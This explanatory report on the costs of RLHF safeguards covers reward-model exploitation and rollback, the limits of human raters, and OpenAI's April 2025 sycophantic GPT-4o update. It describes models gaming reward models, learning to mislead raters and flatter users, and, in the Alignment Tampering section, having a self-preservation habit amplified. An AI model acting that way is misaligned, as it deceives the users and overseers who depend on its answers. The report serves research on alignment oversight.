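The spending seems to have made the reward model somewhat harder to manipulate. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. Skywork's new reward model chose the better answer in 87% of these pairs, compared with 49% for its previous one, which was built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training with the new reward model also produced a better chatbot. On four benchmarks, a version of Llama 3.1 averaged 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with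 an older Skywork reward model and 40.9 after training with the new one. For a company selling that chatbot, careful labelling would have improved performance rather than reducing it. But the new reward model learned from far more data as well as better labels, so the gains can't all be attributed to human checking.

Skywork's human raters were also not fully independent of its AI judges, because they could consult GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both served as judges. The rules made raters responsible for the final decision, but if a rater believed a false claim from one of these models, the mistake could enter the human labels that the team used to guide and test the AI judges.

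## Relabelling and retraining when the reward model is fooled

Even carefully made labels go out of date as training changes a model's outputs, and the model then learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The developer can correct the reward model by having raters judge the new outputs, but by then the model has already earned reward for the exploit. In 2023, AI safety researchers Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt debated online whether this matters and how much it would cost to prevent.

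### Gleave's rollback

The debate began in response to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization in Berkeley. He argued that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit any machine-learning system of the time that did a non-trivial task. A reward model is especially vulnerable because the model being trained earns reward by exploiting it. Fresh judgements from raters help, but the model being trained may find new exploits faster than people can correct them.

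The post also described a "robustness tax", using examples from image recognition, where programs hardened against deliberately misleading pictures do worse on ordinary ones. One hardened program from 2022 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a rate unhardened programs had reached in 2018, so the tax was about four years of progress.

In the comments, Gleave suggested a way to measure a similar tax in RLHF. The developer trains the model against the current reward model, has raters judge the results, and uses their judgements to correct the reward model. The developer then returns the model to its last checkpoint, a copy saved before that training, and repeats the training with the corrected reward model. This can happen once per checkpoint or continue until the reward model agrees with the raters. If the raters noticed an exploit, the developer has discarded the copy that learned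 it, and the remaining copy was never rewarded for it. Gleave expected this to take many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and the slowdown would measure the robustness tax.

He wanted to rewind the model because he wasn't sure that later corrections would undo the damage. If training has rewarded a model for deceiving people, penalizing deception might remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it better.

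### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt thought that ordinary RLHF already tolerates errors well if the developer keeps collecting labels. The reward model only has to be roughly right about what the model being trained is producing now, and each new batch of labels lets the developer optimize a little further. If the reward model is easy to fool, the developer only needs more labels.

He expected that need to be manageable, because larger models seemed to learn from fewer labels and RLHF methods were still improving. Even a weak model can exploit a reward model, so these failures should appear early. They make the product worse, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them. He doubted that briefly rewarding an exploit would do lasting harm, and asked what the rollback would protect other than label efficiency, but he accepted that the raters themselves must be hard to fool.

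Greenblatt repeated the objection under a later FAR.AI post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, and Gleave conceded much of it. Gleave now thought that, with regular corrections, the worst outcome was a model that moved from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He had earlier called lasting harm from rewarding bad behaviour his main concern, but now said it wasn't central to his view.

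Gleave's remaining argument was about how fast the number of labels would grow. It might grow only linearly if one correction also fixes many similar exploits, but it could grow exponentially if raters have to correct most exploits one by one. He also thought RLHF had needed few labels so far because it mostly brought out abilities models already had. Training a model to do something better than any person might take far more labels than people could supply. Companies would then be tempted to train on a cheaper and less reliable measure of success.

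Developers of reasoning models have since turned to cheaper rewards, such as automatic checks of maths or code. This is weak evidence for Gleave's prediction, because these checks can also be more accurate than a rater, which gave developers a reason to switch even if they had plenty of labels.

### Do repeated corrections work?

Gleave's research on Go shows how a system can remain vulnerable after several fixes. His team trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 94 of 100 games after training with 8% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won mainly by luring KataGo into building a large circular group of stones that the adversary could then capture. KataGo's developers trained the program on positions from these attacks, but Scientific American reported that a new adversary still learned to beat the updated version 91% of the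 time.

The team had found the circular trick only after fixing a simpler one, in which the adversary got KataGo to pass too early. After that fix, the adversary went so long without success that the researchers considered cancelling the run. They left it going because they had spare computers, and a few days later the adversary began to win. A developer who stopped checking for exploits during a quiet period like this could wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe.

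The problem is probably less difficult in RLHF than in Go, though. In Go, the adversary could train for as long as it needed against a fixed program. A developer using RLHF can stop training after a short stretch, correct the reward model, and use a KL penalty to limit how far the model being trained moves between corrections.

OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment is a closer comparison, and its results favour Greenblatt's view. Each round started from a fresh copy of the prover, which amounts to a full rollback, and the verifier became harder to fool during training. But the experiment used grade-school maths problems with known answers, so the corrections were always right and took up no rater time.

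In the debate, Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimization should remove the problem altogether, because it has no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that it would only hide the problem, and proposed testing this with an experiment like the one by Gao and colleagues. The 2024 study of such methods later ran that kind of experiment and found the same overoptimization.

A developer may also find some exploits before the main training run. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate model to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The method exposed weaknesses in large reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, and made later RLHF more stable. It requires extra computing power, but it could reduce how often a developer has to relabel and retrain.

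Researchers could test Gleave's and Greenblatt's views by training models of several sizes with and without rollback, using the same number of labels. If Greenblatt is right, larger models should need fewer labels for each exploit corrected, and rollback should make little difference to the finished model. If Gleave is right about labels, the number needed should rise steeply on tasks the model couldn't already do. The experiment should also include questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters can't check, because a model that had learned to hide its exploits might otherwise look fine. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

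### Fresh labels and fixed datasets

The cost of relabelling also depends on how much a developer can achieve with each label. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, while online training collects new ones as the model changes.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a large advantage for online training. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the language model as each batch of choices comes in. It also estimates where the reward model is uncertain and looks for the most informative comparisons. With Google's Gemma models, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. At the pace of Skywork's raters, this would cut labelling time from 80 weeks to eight.

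The result supports Greenblatt's expectation that RLHF would need fewer labels as methods improved. But the online method had several other improvements, so fresh labels may not account for all of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, which extrapolates to 50 times as many online labels as in the reported match. The figures also cover only labels, and a method that needs fewer labels may need more computing per label.

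Online labels can delay a release more than a fixed dataset does, even when a developer needs far fewer of them. Raters can build a fixed dataset while another team is still pretraining the model, and developers can reuse it to try many training settings. But raters can't judge the new model's outputs until the model exists. In the example above, eight weeks of online labelling could delay the release more than 80 weeks of earlier work, unless the company hired enough raters to shorten the online labelling.

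Computing costs can also make online training expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) therefore used a fixed dataset to train agents for long research tasks, so no new attempts at the tasks were needed during training. To build the dataset, a model made several attempts at each task, and an AI judge scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total, so the dataset covered at least about 5,250 tasks.

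According to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), a fixed dataset works less well when the ideal model is far from the reference model, and the best results then require fresh feedback on the model's own outputs. The paper also proposes a method that starts from a fixed dataset and adds new ratings.

Some research described as "online" involves no new human judgements. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a common procedure in which a model writes thousands of new answers in each round and a reward model picks the better ones. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but if the reward model gives an exploit too high a score, it will label the exploit as the better answer in every round.

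### How long the rounds have taken

In 2018, OpenAI formed a larger team to fine-tune language models, and the team finished its initial RLHF project in 2019. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, by a researcher who later led the team, says the team had to build much of the infrastructure while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

The GPT-3 pipeline initially took nine months, later cut to about three. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists its steps as collecting prompts and example answers, training on the examples, collecting comparisons, training reward models, reinforcement learning and human evaluation. Most of these steps also needed debugging and repeating. A new round of labels can be much faster because it doesn't require restarting the whole sequence.

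By 2022, Anthropic was updating its reward models and its assistant about once a week with fresh human feedback, according to its paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper also describes collecting labels in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Meta collected comparisons from the latest version because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's outputs change. Both companies paid for repeated labelling because it improved their models, which fits Greenblatt's argument about commercial incentives.

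### What a rollback would add

To illustrate how much time Gleave's proposal adds, suppose a release has four rounds. In each round, the developer trains the model, raters spend a week judging its outputs, and the developer corrects the reward model. Without rollback, the developer continues from the trained model. With rollback, the developer returns to the model from the start of the round and repeats the training run before continuing. The table shows the total time for three training run lengths, excluding the time to retrain the reward model.

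| Length of each training run | No rollback | Rollback | Rollback, with another week of labelling after each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32 days | 36 days | 64 days |
| 1 week | 56 days | 84 days | 112 days |
| 3 weeks | 112 days | 196 days | 224 days |

The rollback doubles the schedule if raters check the repeated runs, however long each run takes. Without those checks, it adds 13% to the schedule with one-day runs, 50% with one-week runs and 75% with three-week runs.

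A model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much computing for each training run on the same amount of text. A company with enough chips can run more of them in parallel, so it may spend more money on the larger model rather than more time. Labelling still takes four weeks because a larger model's answers don't inherently take longer to read, though raters may need more time if the model writes longer answers or takes on harder tasks.

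Retraining InstructGPT would have taken little extra computing. Repeating all of the largest model's reinforcement learning would have raised the computing used for that stage from about 1.6% to 3.3% of what GPT-3 needed. If reinforcement learning used half as much computing as pretraining, repeating all of it would raise the combined total by a third. But a developer would only need to repeat the runs that used raters' judgements, not those with a sound automatic check.

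A developer could also save time by repeating a run only when raters find an exploit. If they find one in a quarter of the runs, the repeats add an average of seven days to the 56-day schedule. Developers who already restart from the reference model after every batch of labels would lose no extra time, since they discard the model that learned the exploit anyway.

Repeating the training run can also help reveal exploits. Gleave's post suggests comparing a model trained with the corrected reward model to one trained with the old one, because a large difference in their behaviour may point to something the old reward model overrated. Raters would then have fewer outputs to examine.

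A rollback can't remove an exploit that nobody notices, and repeating runs until raters approve can make such exploits more common among the models a developer keeps. Suppose 50% of runs produce no exploit, 40% produce one that raters notice, and 10% produce one that they miss. If the developer repeats each run until raters notice no exploit, about 17% of the models it keeps will have a hidden one.

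## Human raters against more persuasive models

Relabelling helps only if raters notice what is wrong with an output. If more capable models are also more convincing, raters will miss more problems, and a developer will have to pay more for the same protection.

### How the number of raters grows

Suppose a developer wants a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, and raters make mistakes independently. If each rater is right with probability p, a panel of n raters casts on average n(p − 0.5) more right votes than it needs for a tie. The random variation in that number (its standard deviation) is √(np(1 − p)). For 95% reliability, the first figure has to be about 1.645 times the second, which gives

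n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

| Each rater is right | Raters needed | Cost per comparison at $0.67 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | $10 |
| 60% | 65 | $44 |
| 55% | about 270 | $180 |
| 51% | about 6,800 | $4,600 |
| 50% or less | no number is enough | – |

Near 50%, halving a rater's advantage over a coin toss quadruples the panel.

Developers don't need labels this reliable to train a reward model, and they usually do better by putting one rater on each of many comparisons. But the number of comparisons they need still grows in much the same way as raters become less accurate. By a rough rule from learning theory, compared with a label from a rater who is right 70% of the time, a label is worth a sixteenth as much if the rater is right 55% of the time, and a four-hundredth as much if the rater is right 51% of the time.

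So the price of protection rises steeply if raters' accuracy falls towards 50%. It is less clear that better models will push it there.

### An early experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own.

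These raters did not supply the training reward. For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models trained on other people's judgements. For the programs, the model earned reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved of their work more often. The last column below applies the formula above to the raters' accuracy.

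| Task | Rise in approval | Raters' accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Raters needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 130 → no number |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 80 → 2,100 |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 20 → 360 |

Taking the majority vote of three independent raters would have made the first case worse. Before RLHF, the majority would have accepted 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 41% for a single rater. After RLHF, it would have accepted 72%, compared with 65%.

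The raters put in at least as much effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained question-answering model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. One model invented more plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The other wrote tangled programs that the raters struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every one.

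The main dispute is over how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions were then impossible to answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't detect when it had, so training could teach it little except how to sound right.

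Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they went back to the cut passages but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

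The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut prompts explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team says that many companies without a frontier lab's computing power also have to cut long texts, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because a rater short of time can't check a long text either.

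The critics are right that a sensible developer wouldn't train a model on questions it can't answer, so the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence that a model can become much harder to judge without becoming any better at its task. For a highly capable model, the most relevant case is when the model has the information it needs and the judge doesn't. Neither team reported an experiment on that case.

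*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different set-up. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction score rose sharply, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### What persuading the public shows

There is stronger evidence that current models are persuasive in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI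 about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after about eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the AI still moved them 4.1 points more. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

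These people's task differed from a rater's. They gave opinions on political questions that have no answer key, and nobody paid them to be right or asked them to check anything. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. A rater usually compares two answers from the same model. If both are equally persuasive, the persuasion cancels out, so it misleads the rater only when the worse answer is more persuasive.

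Participants could hardly tell when they were being given false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but this wouldn't protect a developer, because raters record their judgements straight away.

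Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but their experiments didn't test it. People who only read a claim, without looking it up, are bad at noticing that it is false, and this probably carries over to raters who work quickly and without tools.

### When raters choose correctly

Even raters who make no mistakes can train a model to do something they don't want. In *Alignment Tampering*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point to two features of RLHF that make this possible. The model in training generates the answers that raters compare, so its habits determine what they can choose between. And a label records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

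To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a model with a deliberate flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the time the model gave a good answer that kept mentioning "AI", and the rest of the time it gave a poor answer that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1, the AI judge, ranked the answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.1%. With twenty human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

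When GPT-4.1 judged two similar answers, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the one with the word 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against that reward model then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, despite a weak KL penalty.

Hiring more raters wouldn't fix this, because each rater already correctly picks the better answer. Even a sound reward model doesn't fix it. When Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that penalized the word, best-of-n still selected more answers containing it, because those answers were better.

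The same method, with best-of-16 sampling, amplified nine other habits, including promoting Coca-Cola, making sexist claims and seeking to preserve the model's own existence. The effect was smaller when the biased answers were only slightly better, with their share rising from 11% to 33%, and it disappeared when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

Correcting the problem lowered quality. One test was close to the rollback that Gleave proposed, except that every round restarted from the original model. By the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist such flaws kept the share of biased answers to at most 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. A third design let the share of biased answers reach 100%, and the model trained with it won more than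 90% of comparisons.

These experiments all started with a model built to have the flaw, and the researchers leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. But it would take little contaminated data. In one of their tests, the bias grew about as much when only 5% of the comparisons linked it to quality. A developer could ask raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in one habit, but someone has to suspect that habit first.

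### Keeping raters accurate

The cost grows so quickly as accuracy falls that making outputs easier to judge can be much cheaper than hiring more raters.

Raters could be given more time, for example. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and Wen's raters had three minutes. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can do the task. Suppose 18 minutes were enough to raise a rater's accuracy from 51.8% to 70%. A panel of 15 would then need 4.5 hours in total to reach 95% reliability, whereas a panel of 2,100 raters with three minutes each and 51.8% accuracy would need 105 hours. No one has measured how much the extra time would improve accuracy, but a much smaller gain could still be worth the money.

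A restricted format can help in the same way. The AI in the persuasion experiments wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds before each reply, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, though it was still as persuasive as they were. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much a length limit alone would help. The delay wouldn't affect a rater judging a finished text.

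The limit on message length reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. If a rater needs a minute to check each claim and earns $20 an hour, checking all of them costs about $4 instead of $12. But people felt they had learned less from the shorter messages, so part of the saving comes from making the product less useful.

A cap on optimization can stop training before the model learns to manipulate raters. In Wen's experiment, stopping at the start would have sacrificed almost no accuracy, because training hardly improved it. In the corrected version, it would have sacrificed 23 points. A loose cap may also give little protection. When Hahm and colleagues retrained their model so that its habit of mentioning "AI" no longer depended on the prompt, 45% of single answers contained the term. This rose to 65% with best-of-2 and 97% with best-of-16.

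The cap also works only if raters can judge the reference model. It gives no protection if that model already argues more persuasively than a champion debater. As reference models become more persuasive, developers will have to rely more on formats, tools and time.

### Can careful thought protect a rater?

These remedies assume that people judge well when they have enough time and help. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, doubts that this holds in general. He thinks human judgement may fail as image classifiers do on pictures altered to fool them. He used to think that people go wrong in rare edge cases, but came to suspect that they judge sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs and often badly outside it. He also thinks manipulators have an advantage, because they can easily measure whether they have persuaded someone, while defenders have no simple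 way to tell manipulation from useful information. RLHF provides such a measurement, because its reward is an estimate of human approval.

Another AI safety researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge. Their snap judgements may well fail in strange situations, but people who reason deliberately should often notice that a situation is strange. Such reasoning has also worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from.

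Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people. But he expected it to be wrong often before then, and thought that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach the right answer. He compared a very persuasive but wrong argument, which misleads explicit reasoning, to an altered picture that fools a classifier. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He thought this check could stop much manipulation by other people but would probably fail against much stronger optimization. The researcher agreed on balance that very persuasive wrong arguments probably exist, but thought this was less clear than the existence of pictures that fool classifiers.

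They disagree less than it first seems, since both think that deliberation helps and takes time. A developer needs to know whether a rater can spot a misleading output within the minutes the developer pays for. Wen's raters also reported their confidence. On the questions, RLHF led them to accept more wrong answers with complete confidence, which supports Dai. When they accepted wrong programs, they were mostly 75% confident, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. This partly supports the reply, although they still accepted the programs.

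If raters can tell when they are unable to judge a comparison reliably, a developer could let them skip it. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on half the comparisons and 40% on the rest, for an average of 60%. By the rule from learning theory, dropping the second half would make each remaining label worth nine times as much as the average label before, so the developer would get much more for its money even if it paid for the skipped comparisons. But raters would tend to skip the comparisons where the model's ability most exceeds their own, so the developer would lose human feedback on the tasks where a more capable model would be most useful.

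## OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o

Hired raters are instructed to check what they read, but chatbot users who rate answers are not. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight in training ChatGPT and released a version that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

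### How OpenAI trained and checked its updates

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

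OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the new model, using fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything felt wrong, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

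No test in this process specifically tracked sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to please them. The Model Spec already instructed the model to avoid it.

### The new reward

The April update changed how training used memory, recent data and user feedback. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were sensible to use because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

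Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer at first scores 1 point less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still wins by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training begins to favour it.

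Ratings from users are also nearly free. If one in a thousand ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down once a week, OpenAI would have collected 500,000 ratings a week. At the 2023 price of $0.67 a label, the same number from hired raters would have cost $335,000.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it was too easy to over-optimize. He also wonders who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button. He quotes John Schulman, who worked on the 2022 overoptimization experiment and thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who wrote a business plan has more reason to enjoy praise for it than a hired rater does. Collecting millions of ratings doesn't cancel this bias, because most people share it.

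It is unclear how new this use of feedback was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, describes these ratings as a normal part of training. People involved in the training also told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons (Mint, *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*). The April update probably increased OpenAI's reliance on users' approval rather than starting it.

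### Launch and rollback

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
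| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the model was better. Casper and colleagues had warned about this overlap between training and evaluation. Only the expert testers' judgement was largely independent of the new reward, and OpenAI overruled them.

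### What the New York Times added

The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to the article, staff narrowed many candidate versions of the update to a handful for A/B testing, and the one that did best became known internally as HH.

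| | OpenAI's accounts | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Testers' doubts | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off, according to one member |
| Sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | The team set up a Slack channel to discuss it, according to three employees |
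| Cause | The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, and OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback | OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |

OpenAI's account and the Times's differ most on the warning about sycophancy. If the Times is right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the launch, rather than just feeling uneasy about the tone. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI does say that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

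The finding that users returned more often also comes from the Times's unnamed sources. But OpenAI has confirmed that its A/B tests included usage patterns. Its spokesperson told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users come back because returning users show that ChatGPT is useful. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used it.

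A company that measures success by the return rate can count harm as success. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but in either case a company can't tell from a rising return rate whether its users are doing well.

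### A rollback that kept some of the flattery

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. CEO Sam Altman had posted that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions he meant, but that OpenAI didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

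OpenAI removed the version that embarrassed it but accepted some sycophancy rather than give up capabilities, which is an example of the performance tax. The decision to accept some sycophancy affected users for much longer than the April update did, because GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that sycophancy caused the crises, and the April update was live too briefly to explain most of them. But they involve a kind of agreement that is less visible than the praise people mocked online, and that can do the most damage to the users least likely to complain about it.

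### A mistake or a response to pressure?

The case tests whether a company would give up an update because a few experts had doubts they couldn't quantify. OpenAI's update had scored well, and users preferred it in short tests. The case doesn't test whether a company would pay for a very expensive safeguard, because Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

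On one reading, competition erodes any protection that users don't notice. Users' approval was cheap to collect and pushed the model towards flattery, and the flattering version then did better on short-term commercial measures. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting a sycophantic chatbot, as long as they kept selecting the version that users liked best.

On the other reading, OpenAI made an error and the market corrected it. Lambert considers the change a simple mistake in training and evaluation, though he writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought it was deliberate. He had talked to people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, and keeping users engaged was not remotely their concern. He wrote this in May 2025, before the Times reported how much the return rate mattered to the product team. Both reports can be true, because the people who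 train a model may not be the ones who decide which version to release.

The backlash supports the second reading only for obvious flattery. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said that it had potential. People could share examples like this and laugh at them, so within days the harm to OpenAI's reputation outweighed the approval the update had gained. The alignment tax was negative here, because a check for sycophancy would have given OpenAI a better product. GG's milder flattery produced no comparable backlash, and OpenAI kept it.

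### Which checks OpenAI adopted

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to publish fuller release notes.

OpenAI kept the first promise and went further. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, which added a direct counterweight to users' approval. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

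OpenAI did not say whether the scorer used in training also produced the test results. If the same scorer did both, some of the improvement could be overoptimization. GPT-5 still used users' preferences to help train its router, the part of the system that decides which model answers a question.

The tests were weaker on long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared the two models in October 2025, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots from April 2026, cites legal filings in which plaintiffs suing OpenAI treat the system card as evidence of badly inadequate testing. The plaintiffs have an interest in that conclusion, but a fixed set of messages can easily miss a problem that builds up over weeks.

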